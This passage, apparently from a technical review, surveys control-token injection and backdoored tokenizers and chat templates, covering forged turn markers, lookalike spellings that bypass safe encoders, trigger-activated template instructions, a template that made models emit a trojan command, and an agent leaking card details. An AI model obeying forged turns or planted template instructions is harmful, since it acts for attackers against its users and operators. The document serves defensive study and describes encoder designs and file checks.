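Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models released between 2023 and 2025. Each prompt contained a document with an injected instruction telling the model to either drop its task and output a certain word or reveal a secret. Escaping reduced the success rate of the first attack from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini. The change on GPT-4.1 mini, from 96% to 94%, was not statistically significant, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the instruction, with or without escaping. Escaping did not significantly change how often any model revealed the secret.

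Even the 14-point drop on GPT-4o mini overstates the protection, because it is an average across formats, and an attacker can choose the most effective one. Escaping cut the success rate of forged Llama 3 markers on that model from 56% to 12%, but "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels succeeded every time with or without escaping. An instruction with no markers succeeded in about 90% of trials.

These tests probably understate how much escaping helps on some servers. Rashidi sent each prompt to a hosted API as a single user message and assumes the markers arrived as ordinary text. On a server that converts such markers into reserved ids, escaping the angle brackets would also prevent the conversion.

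Rashidi concludes that developers should leave escaping on as a harmless extra but shouldn't rely on it. Escaping is probably not harmless for a coding agent, though. In the example file, it would change the quotation marks as well as the marker, and it would also alter every other string and comparison in the program. An operator whose encoder can't produce control tokens has little reason to accept these changes.

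### Writing control tokens as numbers

A better approach leaves the message unchanged and lets only the template add reserved ids. Mistral adopted it early. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's first tokenizer encoded the instruction markers as text along with the message, so a user could type them. Every later version encodes only the message as text and inserts the marker ids directly around it. The markers still have written forms, but only so that people can refer to them.

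This protection is part of Mistral's encoder, so another encoder that uses the same vocabulary doesn't automatically have it. Yang and colleagues forged turns with real reserved ids in Ministral-3-8B, a recent Mistral model, when they used standard tokenization.

The Qwen-7B tokenizer originally treated special-token markers in text as ordinary characters by default, which prevented injection. Alibaba's developers reversed this default because it conflicted with "(albeit unsafe) practice in the community" and required an extra step from other programmers. The change, Qwen's *refactor tokenization and update readme*, added a note that injection prevention was now off by default. Qwen's own chat function remained safe because it wrote the turn markers as ids and encoded each message with no special tokens allowed. Developers who built the prompt as one string lost the protection unless they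 turned it back on.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' method, nameless tokenization, applies this design to models whose published tokenizers lack it. A nameless token has an id and an embedding, but no string that an encoder converts into it. The method has three steps.

1. **Build an encoder for text.** The operator copies the tokenizer, empties its table of added tokens and removes the step that automatically adds markers such as start-of-text, which would otherwise put one in every piece of text. The copy has the same vocabulary and merge rules as the original.
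2. **Let the template write the control tokens.** The software renders the template with a placeholder instead of each message. Any control token's spelling in the result must then have come from the template, so the software cuts the string there and writes the reserved id directly.
3. **Encode everything else in maximal runs.** The text between two control tokens goes through the new encoder in one piece, even if it includes both template text and a message.

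The third step keeps harmless text in its usual tokens. Qwen's template, for example, puts a line break after the tag that opens a tool result. If the result also starts with a line break, the default encoder can merge the two into one token. Encoding the result separately from the template would produce two tokens, which would rarely have appeared in that position in the model's training data.

Suppose the coding agent's file also contains the tag that closes a tool result. With Qwen3, the treatments have the following effects.

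| Treatment of the file | End-of-text marker | Closing tag | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | reserved id | reserved id | a false end of document, and a tool result that closes too early |
| Deletion | removed | removed | an altered program |
| `split_special_tokens` | ordinary tokens | reserved id | a tool result that closes too early |
| Nameless tokenization | ordinary tokens | ordinary tokens | the file as written |

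Nameless tokenization catches the closing tag because it empties the whole table, including the tokens that the model's files don't label as special.

The same difference appears across Yang and colleagues' 16,415 altered spellings. The option reduced the share of spellings that produced a reserved id from 27.3% to 5.1% (18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B), and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero. The zero follows from the design, because BPE cannot produce an id that was reachable only through the table.

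Nameless tokenization also had no measurable effect on ordinary prompts. Yang and colleagues tested it on 296 prompts for judging sentiment, comparing sentences and answering questions, using models from five tokenizer families. Every prompt was split into the same tokens as with default tokenization. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% by default, and the difference came entirely from gpt-oss-20b, whose answers varied slightly between runs.

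These prompts were plain prose, so they can't reveal every problem. Some vocabularies have added tokens for ordinary strings, such as the HTML tags in Google's first Gemma. If the table is emptied, the tokenizer could split those strings in a way the model isn't used to. An operator with such a model could keep the harmless entries and remove the rest.

The placeholders can also cause errors, because some templates trim a message or search it for a tag, and neither operation would work on a placeholder. Comparing the two encodings on real conversations without markers should reveal these errors. The input marking in llama.cpp labels the text that came from a message and needs no placeholders, but the label could be lost when a template uses a join operation to combine several strings. The result counts as message text only if every part did, so joining an outsider's text with template text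 could remove its label. Simple concatenation is safe because it keeps the pieces and their labels separate.

### What rewriting costs when the text contains markers

Yang and colleagues measured the damage from deletion, masking and escaping with 200 test items about text that contains markers. Each item had a block with a line of context, such as an entry from a server log, and a short transcript that included two of the model's own control tokens. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each one with the word "REDACTED". The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

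| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Replace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Deletion | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Default tokenization does badly partly because a model that copies a marker has to output the marker's reserved id, which can end the reply. With nameless tokenization, the model reads the marker as ordinary text and can write it the same way.

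Masking did slightly better than nameless tokenization at replacing markers, probably because a uniform placeholder is easier to find than several different markers. Masking can't help with copying, because it removes the original text.

The items are artificial, and they don't show how often real messages contain markers. Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence with their encoder, which changes a tool result only if it contains a control token's spelling. It changed none of the 545 harmless tool results they took from simulated banking, Slack and travel tasks. For agents doing tasks like these, deletion would rarely do any damage. Agents that work on chat software or read server logs are much more likely to encounter markers.

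### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues' encoder removes the same matching step but divides the prompt differently. It separately encodes the trusted text before the tool result, the tool result, and the trusted text after it. Tokens can't merge across these boundaries, so the tokenized prompt may differ slightly from the default. In 120 test cases per model, it was at most one token longer for Qwen3-8B and never longer for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate encoding also ensures that each token comes entirely from one source, which is convenient for defences that label tokens by origin.

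They warn about two ways of building such an encoder that fail without an error message. One is to rely on `split_special_tokens`, which skips tool and reasoning markers in many models. The other is to call the library's BPE component directly. This bypasses the table of added tokens, but also the steps that prepare text for BPE, so the encoder drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer could easily miss this because control tokens are usually plain English letters and punctuation, which still encode correctly. The tests should therefore include emoji, accented words and leading spaces, and should check that decoding returns the original text.

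Zhan and colleagues also ran agents on 57 ordinary tasks, three times each. The agents completed 69.0% of them with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 14 points, so it rules out a large drop in the completion rate but not a small one.

The encoder protects only the text that the operator has identified as untrusted, and the model can copy that text into its own messages. For example, it may quote part of a web page in its reply, which the server will include in the next prompt as an assistant message. If the operator treats assistant messages as trusted, a marker that was harmless in the tool result then becomes a control token. It is safer to encode the content of every message as ordinary text, including the model's own replies. The program should then store the model's genuine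 tool requests as structured data, so that the template can write their tags again.

### When a reserved id is part of the base vocabulary

Emptying the table is enough only if BPE can't produce a reserved id on its own. In most models, the control tokens come after the base vocabulary that BPE uses. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot, which has five tool markers inside the base vocabulary. An operator should check for such ids before relying on either method.

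For Kimi-K2, Zhan and colleagues replace BPE with a search for the shortest allowed sequence of tokens. The search uses the same kind of graph as GlitchPatch but leaves out all edges with reserved ids. Let *d*(*j*) be the smallest number of tokens that spell the first *j* bytes, with *d*(0) = 0. Then

*d*(*j*) = 1 + min *d*(*i*), over every *i* < *j* for which bytes *i* + 1 to *j* form a token outside *C*

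An allowed path always exists, because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 byte values. For example, a toy vocabulary might contain single characters, the longer tokens "[e", "en" and "end", and the reserved token "[end]". If the untrusted text is "[end]", the search proceeds as follows.

| Text so far | Last token on a shortest path | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| [ | [ | 1 |
| [e | [e | 1 |
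| [en | n or en | 2 |
| [end | end | 2 |
| [end] | ] | 3 |

The result is "[", "end" and "]". On Kimi-K2 the method kept out all five reserved ids, and decoding returned the original text exactly.

The shortest path may differ from the split that BPE would have chosen. If BPE had learned "[e" as its first merge, it would have split the rest of this string into single characters, giving four tokens instead of three. Using the search for all untrusted text could therefore give the model unusual splits of harmless words. An operator could avoid this by running BPE first and using the search only when the output contains a reserved id.

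### Attacks that the guarantee does not cover

An encoder that meets all three conditions can still let through a successful attack written in plain language, such as the job applicant's hidden sentence from the first section.

Lookalike markers also get through safe encoding. A model may still recognise a marker as the start of a new turn when it is misspelled or encoded as ordinary text, even though it has no reserved id in either case. Zhan and colleagues searched for the best alternative spellings and recovered most of the original attack's success on the models they tested. Safe encoding can also make one kind of attack work better. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, forged system turns succeeded 46.9% of the time as reserved ids and 68.0% as ordinary text, possibly because the injected instruction then stays inside the user's current turn. An operator who changes the encoder should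 therefore repeat the attack tests on the model.

The encoder never runs on token ids that a caller supplies, so a server that accepts them still has to reject reserved ids or re-encode the input.

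## Checking tokenizer and template files from other people

Nameless tokenization treats every control token in the template as genuine, and any encoder depends on the vocabulary it loads. An operator who downloads an open model often gets both the template and the vocabulary from a stranger, because developers typically release a model at full precision and other people then publish compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

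Most of those versions use GGUF, a format that packs the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. In other formats, the template is a separate file or a field in the tokenizer's configuration (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*).

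| Part | What it controls | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | the string that each id stands for | swap words in the input or output |
| Merge rules | how text splits into tokens | produce more tokens and unfamiliar splits |
| Normalizer | clean-up of text before splitting | rewrite a message |
| Added-token table | control tokens and their labels | change which markers the software recognises |
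| Chat template | the layout of the whole prompt | add or remove instructions |

The template is a program written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions, and the serving software runs it on every request. Changing the tokenizer or template files can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Altered vocabularies and merge rules

A model learns to associate each id with a string, so anyone who changes that string changes what the model appears to read or write. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes a substitute tokenizer that encoded chosen words as different tokens and left all other text alone. HiddenLayer's edited vocabularies, mentioned in the first section, altered the model's output. Fine-tuning doesn't rebuild the vocabulary, so the change carries over into any model derived from the altered one. HiddenLayer gives no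 success rates, but the replacement happens automatically whenever the model outputs the edited token.

Merge rules affect cost. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Zhang altered the merge rules of five small models and encoded the same English, Hindi and Chinese sentences before and after the change. The number of tokens per character rose by between 100% and 128%. For GPT-2, a 4,000-token window that had held about 12,500 characters of English now held about 5,900. At the article's assumed price of $8 per million tokens, a thousand requests of 1,500 characters would cost $8.17 instead of $3.85.

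The article says that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but its figures support this only for Chinese (114%, compared with 112% for English and 75% for Hindi). It didn't measure answer quality, which would probably suffer too. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) notes that careless reordering of merge rules produces unfamiliar encodings and unreachable tokens.

### BadTemplate

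*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can edit only the chat template. The attacker publishes the altered tokenizer, with or without the model, and waits for someone to use it. The template adds a sentence to the system message telling the model to give a certain label to any text that contains a trigger. In the word-level variant, the trigger is a short meaningless word, and in the sentence-level variant, it is an ordinary sentence, which is less conspicuous.

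Wang and colleagues tested five classification tasks, such as detecting spam and sorting news, on six open models from Phi-3.5-mini to Llama-3.1-70B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 as closed models. They couldn't edit those three models' templates, so they put the sentence directly into the system message.

The success rate is the share of triggered texts to which the model gave the attacker's label, including texts where that label was correct. A model that ignored the trigger would therefore score about 50% on a task with two labels. The table averages the paper's results for each group of models.

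| Task | Labels | Score if ignored | Open, word | Open, sentence | Closed, word | Closed, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 88% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Spam | 2 | 50% | 89% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| News topics | 4 | 25% | 76% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Product types | 6 | 17% | 43% | 36% | 97% | 96% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 7% | 58% | 56% | 99.9% | 99.97% |

Results varied widely among the open models. On product types, the word-level attack succeeded 79% of the time on DeepSeek-7B but had no measurable effect on Mistral-Small. Wang and colleagues think models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable, which fits the results for the closed models. Accuracy on texts without a trigger usually changed little, but Mistral-Small's accuracy at detecting spam fell from 77% to 52%, which a user might well notice.

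Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag the altered files. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. It called a template malicious in 15 of the 200 attempts and never flagged 35 of the templates. It didn't flag any clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

### Templates that wait for a trigger

BadTemplate puts its sentence into every prompt, so anyone who prints a rendered prompt can see it. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that searches the user's latest message for an ordinary trigger phrase and adds a hidden instruction only if it finds one. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to the one the original template would produce.

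Across eighteen models, the hidden instruction cut average accuracy on simple factual questions from 90% to 15%. Accuracy with the instruction ranged from 0.2% in Llama-3.1-70B to 68% in Qwen3-4B. Results were similar across four serving programs. In a separate test, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and in none of the three runs without the trigger.

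Defences against prompt injection gave little useful protection. Most mark or filter text from outside, but this instruction arrives in the system message. One defence reduced the attack's success on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Criminals have started using altered templates. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. That is a tiny share of the repositories, but the scan may have missed other malicious models.

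Two of the models had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the uploader did not change the template until 26 November 2026. The change made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run the trojan. Someone who had checked the template a day earlier would have missed the attack. The other three models used a trigger to make coding agents download and run a script.

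### Moving a vocabulary to another model

Developers sometimes give one model (the base) tokens from another (the donor), for example so that they can combine the two. The base needs a vector for each new token. Common tools describe the donor's vector as a weighted sum of tokens that both models have, then apply the same weights to the base's vectors for those tokens:

*x*(donor) ≈ Σ βⱼ *e*ⱼ(donor), and then *x*(base) = Σ βⱼ *e*ⱼ(base)

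Both sums use the same weights βⱼ but different vectors *e*ⱼ. In a simplified example, two shared tokens A and B have almost the same vector in the donor and very different ones in the base. A new token defined as A − B then has a vector close to zero in the donor and a large one in the base.

| Model | A | B | A − B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.0, −0.1) | 0.10 |
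| Base | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.0, 1.0) | (1.0, −1.0) | 1.41 |

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to plant tokens that rarely appear in the donor's output but do appear in the base's output after the transfer. The attacker only adds one token and its vector to the donor. In 10 of 20 pairings of small models, the planted token appeared in at least half of the base's replies on one or more sets of prompts, but in at most 5% of the donor's replies.

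A single donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 base models, with a separate planted token for each. In eight of the base models, the token appeared in over 99% of replies. Fine-tuning the base model afterwards helped mainly on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data, and merging the model with a clean copy didn't remove the token. The scanner based on Land and Bartolo's audit missed the planted token in all 20 pairings. A simpler precaution is to compare the donor's vocabulary with its developer's release before the transfer, since the attack needs an extra vocabulary entry.

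### A checking procedure

Every check below needs a trustworthy original to compare against. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns against trusting a model by its name alone, so the operator should confirm that the account that uploaded it belongs to the developer. The operator should then download a fixed revision, because an uploader can change the files later.

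1. **Compare hashes.** A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes. The operator compares the hashes of all tokenizer, template and weight files with those of the developer's release, and repeats the comparison whenever the model loads.
2. **Diff the template.** A line-by-line comparison shows every addition. The backdoors in Fogel and colleagues' study added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.
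3. **Render fixed conversations.** The operator runs the same test messages through both sets of files and compares the resulting ids. The messages should cover tools, reasoning and several languages.
4. **Encode and decode sample text.** The result should match the original, apart from any clean-up that the developer intended.
5. **List every added token.** The list gives each token's id, spelling and declared type. It should match the developer's, and the operator still has to test which control tokens a message can produce.

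| Alteration | Hashes | Template diff | Fixed conversations | Round trip | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template always adds an instruction | catch | catches | catch | misses | misses |
| Template adds one after a trigger | catch | catches | usually miss | misses | misses |
| An id gets a different string | catch | misses | sometimes catch | sometimes catches | misses |
| Changed merge rules | catch | misses | usually catch | misses | misses |
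| Changed normalizer | catch | misses | sometimes catch | sometimes catches | misses |
| Control token loses its "special" label | catch | misses | miss | misses | catches |
| Extra added token | catch | misses | miss | misses | catches |
| Changed embedding | catch, in the weight file | misses | miss | misses | misses |

The round-trip check can miss a changed token string. Suppose id 500 stands for "open" and someone changes its string to "close". The altered tokenizer may encode "open" as "op" and "en", which decode correctly, so the check passes. But when the model outputs 500 for "open", the user sees "close". Comparing the altered vocabulary with the original id by id catches this and takes little time. The round-trip check does catch NVIDIA's example, in which "deny" and "allow" share one id, because that id can decode to only one of them.

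Comparing hashes detects the widest range of changes, but it is hard to do with a GGUF file that someone else made. Compression changes the weights, so the file's hash can't match that of the developer's release. The operator has to extract the template and vocabulary and compare them with the developer's. This leaves the weights unchecked, along with anything attached after them, such as the trojan that Düzgün found. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes a single token's embedding and leaves the tokenizer file unchanged, so comparing tokenizers would miss it.

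The safest option is for operators to compress the developer's release themselves. If they can't, they can at least ignore the bundled template, since llama.cpp's server can load one from a separate file.

A perfect match proves only that the files are the developer's own. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that no file scanner can recognise harmful behaviour trained into the weights, because the behaviour looks like any other ability until something triggers it.

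### How hubs and loading software have responded

In 2024, a flaw in the model-loading software llama-cpp-python allowed a template to run arbitrary code on the user's computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do, but a template can still add a sentence to the prompt because templates normally add text.

Fogel and colleagues reported their attack in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it wasn't a vulnerability in its system and planned no immediate changes. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Hugging Face's scanners later passed the researchers' poisoned test model because they check for malware and unsafe code, and a template is plain text.

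KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories in the criminal cases by 29 November, two days after Düzgün's article. An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads.

Fogel and colleagues propose that hubs scan for templates that search the user's message for a particular string and then add to the system message. They concede that an attacker could disguise this pattern. Manual review may be practical, since the 1.8 million GGUF files contain only 3,130 distinct templates.

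Signing would help detect altered copies. Holmes (2026), in *Tampered Tokenizers*, an article from the consultancy ControlPlane, recommends an open-source tool that signs all of a model's files together, so that software can refuse to load them if any have changed. NVIDIA's model registry already uses this kind of signing, but GGUF files generally circulate without signatures. A signature identifies the publisher and shows that nothing has changed since the model was signed. An attacker can sign a malicious model too, so the operator still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

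## How much authority a control token carries

A safe encoder removes the reserved ids from a forged turn, but the model still receives the markers as ordinary text. How much the encoder helps therefore depends on whether models respond to the ids or to the text.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured the effect of forging system and user markers together. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated Slack, travel and banking tasks and encounter an attacker's instruction in a tool result. In the plain version of the attack, the instruction followed a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The template version kept the same words but used the model's own markers to present that line as a system message and the instruction as a user message. This raised the attack's average success rate across six open models from 5.18% to 32.05%.

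| Model | Plain text | Model's own template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% |

*ChatInject* reports that the attack success rate rose from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks which tool an agent calls after reading a poisoned result. Another model's template usually worked less well than the target's own. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss followed 10.8% of the injections in Qwen3's template and none of those in GLM-4.5's.

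These results don't show whether the effect comes from the markers' reserved ids or their familiar text. Chang and colleagues reached the models through hosted services, which don't reveal the ids a model receives. When they spelled the markers in lookalike Unicode characters, the success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as with no markers. But that change removes the familiar text along with any reserved ids.

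### The same characters with different ids

Zhan and colleagues ran open models on their own server so they could keep the text fixed and change only the token ids. They used 400 InjecAgent cases of "direct harm", in which the attacker wants a harmful action, and 400 of "data stealing". In each case, they replaced the tool's real answer with a forged block that closed the tool result, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and then opened a new user turn. An attack succeeded if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

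Splitting the markers into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and unfamiliar tokens alone can change a model's behaviour. The experiment's control therefore keeps the reserved ids and instead splits ordinary words in the tool result until the prompt is equally long.

| Condition | Markers | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved ids | none |
| Split | ordinary tokens | in the markers |
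| Matched | reserved ids | the same number, in ordinary words |
| Plain text | role names in words, such as "System:" | not matched |

The first three conditions decode to exactly the same characters. Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

Δ = success rate(matched) − success rate(split)

For direct harm on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates are 97.8% and 39.7%, a difference of 58.1 percentage points. The paper reports 58.2 because it subtracts before rounding. The published figures fit 1,174 and 476 successes, each out of 1,200 trials (three runs of 400 cases). The difference is 698 trials, or 58.17 points.

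| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
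| Seed-OSS-36B | data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

The reserved and matched rates never differ by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens have little effect. Removing the reserved ids changes the rate substantially in three of the four families. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a forged turn without reserved ids worked less often than an injection with no markers.

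Qwen3-8B, the exception, followed the split version almost as often as the original, and 55 points more often than plain text in the direct-harm cases, so most of the attack's effect on this model comes from the markers' text. Capitalising the first letter of each marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on every other model in the test, including the larger Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B seems to respond to the exact spelling of its markers even when it receives them as ordinary tokens.

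The gap also appears in AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent completes the attacker's whole task. Llama's gap is smaller in percentage points on AgentDojo because fewer attacks succeed at all. On the banking tasks, removing the ids cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 19.1% to 6.7%, a drop of about two thirds, compared with three fifths in the direct-harm cases. Qwen3-8B's gap was 10.3 points across 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, slightly larger than on InjecAgent. In a second set of pairs, removing the ids cut the success rate from 23.6% to 18.4% on banking tasks and from 30.2% to 4.7% on travel tasks, so Qwen3-8B's reliance on text varies between tasks.

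### Swapping the vectors

Zhan and colleagues tested what gives the reserved id its effect. In all 510 of the benchmark's direct-harm cases, they kept the forged turn's token sequence and replaced only the embedding vector at each marker.

| Vector at each marker | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| another control token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| the most similar ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
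| the average of the marker's ordinary pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| no swap, marker split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The substitute control token for Qwen3 normally marks the end of a text, and the one for Llama normally marks a call to a built-in tool. Both worked about as well as the genuine turn markers, so these models seem to require only a vector that resembles a control token's, rather than a particular marker.

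Zhan and colleagues conclude that the authority lies in the single vector at the marker's position. The Llama results support this well. The averaged vector also fills a single position but does much worse, so using one token instead of several can't be the whole explanation. On Qwen3-8B, all the rates are within ten points of each other, so the choice of vector has at most a small effect. They also didn't swap in a randomly chosen ordinary token, so the experiment doesn't show how similar a vector has to be to the marker's original one.

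The Llama result is a problem for a defence that only blocks reserved ids, because an ordinary token can have almost the same effect. *MetaBreak* (2025) had already used ordinary tokens in place of special ones to get past restrictions on online services. Zhan and colleagues tested the same weakness by searching among other spellings of the markers that produced no reserved ids, then trying the best one on new cases.

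| Model | Best attack without the encoder | Original markers, encoded safely | Best other spelling, encoded safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

The encoder's benefit shrinks to between 1.6 and 12.2 points against an attacker who can test many spellings, and anyone can run such a search on an open model. The large identity gaps therefore measure protection against attackers who copy the published markers, and they overstate it against more persistent ones.

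### Where the preference comes from

A marker's vector has no authority until training gives it some. To find out when this happens, Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned versions don't stop at the end of a turn, so comparing the number of tool calls would be unfair. The team instead supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token.

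The margin is the attacker's tool score minus the user's tool score, and the effect is the difference in that margin between the matched and split prompts. A positive effect means that the reserved ids raise the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's, and each unit multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
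| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

None of the three models had a clear preference for the reserved ids beforehand, and all three moved towards them. This is what one would expect if models learn what a marker means from conversations where it appears only at real boundaries.

The sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS ends at +0.33, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4, yet removing the ids lowered the attack success rate on that model by 58.6 points in the main experiment. The measurement starts after the model has begun a tool call, so it leaves out any reasoning and the decision to call a tool. It is good evidence for the direction of the change but a poor estimate of how often attacks succeed.

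Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. Zhan and colleagues ran the direct-harm cases with this step on and off, and it made a large difference.

| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Split | 74.7% | 35.7% |
| Identity gap | 8.8 | 49.8 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B behaves much more like Llama. Forged turns with reserved ids still worked, while most without them failed, usually because the model made no tool call at all. The gap in the data-stealing cases also grew, from 0.4 to 26.2 points, and on Qwen3-32B the direct-harm gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. To explain this, Zhan and colleagues propose that a reserved marker signals a new turn immediately, whereas the model has to work out from ordinary text that a turn has begun.

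If that is right, reasoning helps the attacker here by leading the model to accept a forgery. An operator should test an encoder with the reasoning setting the application will use, since the result for one setting is weak evidence about the other.

### Forged turns inside a user's message

Yang and colleagues found that the id mattered much less in one of their main tests. The models judged sentiment, compared sentences or answered questions about a passage. The attacker's text, placed at the end of the user's message, included an instruction to output a fixed string, and the attack succeeded if that string appeared in the reply.

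To forge a user turn, the attacker closed the message, added a one-word assistant reply and opened another user turn containing the instruction. The team also forged system turns and tool results, and compared nameless tokenization with methods that rewrite the markers. The table shows success rates averaged over five models, except for tool results, which are averaged over two because only two of the templates have a tool role.

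| Attack | Default | Deletion | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

A forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with the reserved ids and still succeeded 92.8% of the time without them. An instruction with no markers succeeded 62.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute 7.1 points to the ids and 30.4 points to the markers' appearance. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones whose ids had been removed.

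Most of the 7.1-point average drop came from one of the five models, Ministral-3-8B, whose compliance with the forged turns fell from 100% to 67.2% without the ids. The other four followed at least 98% of the forged turns with or without the ids, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of the id on them. When the injected instruction was instead framed as a verification step, the average rose slightly without the ids, from 90.8% to 92.0%.

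Reserved ids cut the rate at which models obeyed forged tool results from 33.1% to 7.4%, but the drop comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 66.2% to 14.5%. Ministral almost never obeyed a forged tool result, with or without reserved ids. The result still matters for anyone running Qwen3.8-27B as an agent, because the usual tokenizer option doesn't cover that model's tool markers.

Forged system turns became more successful on three of the models.

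| Model | Reserved ids | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0% | 99.0% |

The design of Yang and colleagues' attack probably also helps explain why it was weaker with reserved ids than as ordinary text. In the Llama version, the forged block adds an empty user turn after the instruction. With reserved ids, the model has to respond to that empty turn, and the attacker's instruction is in an earlier message. As ordinary text, the instruction sits near the end of the message that the model is answering. On this reading, the reserved ids weakened the attack because the attacker had arranged the turns badly, and a better forgery might not have the same problem.

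### Adding a defensive instruction

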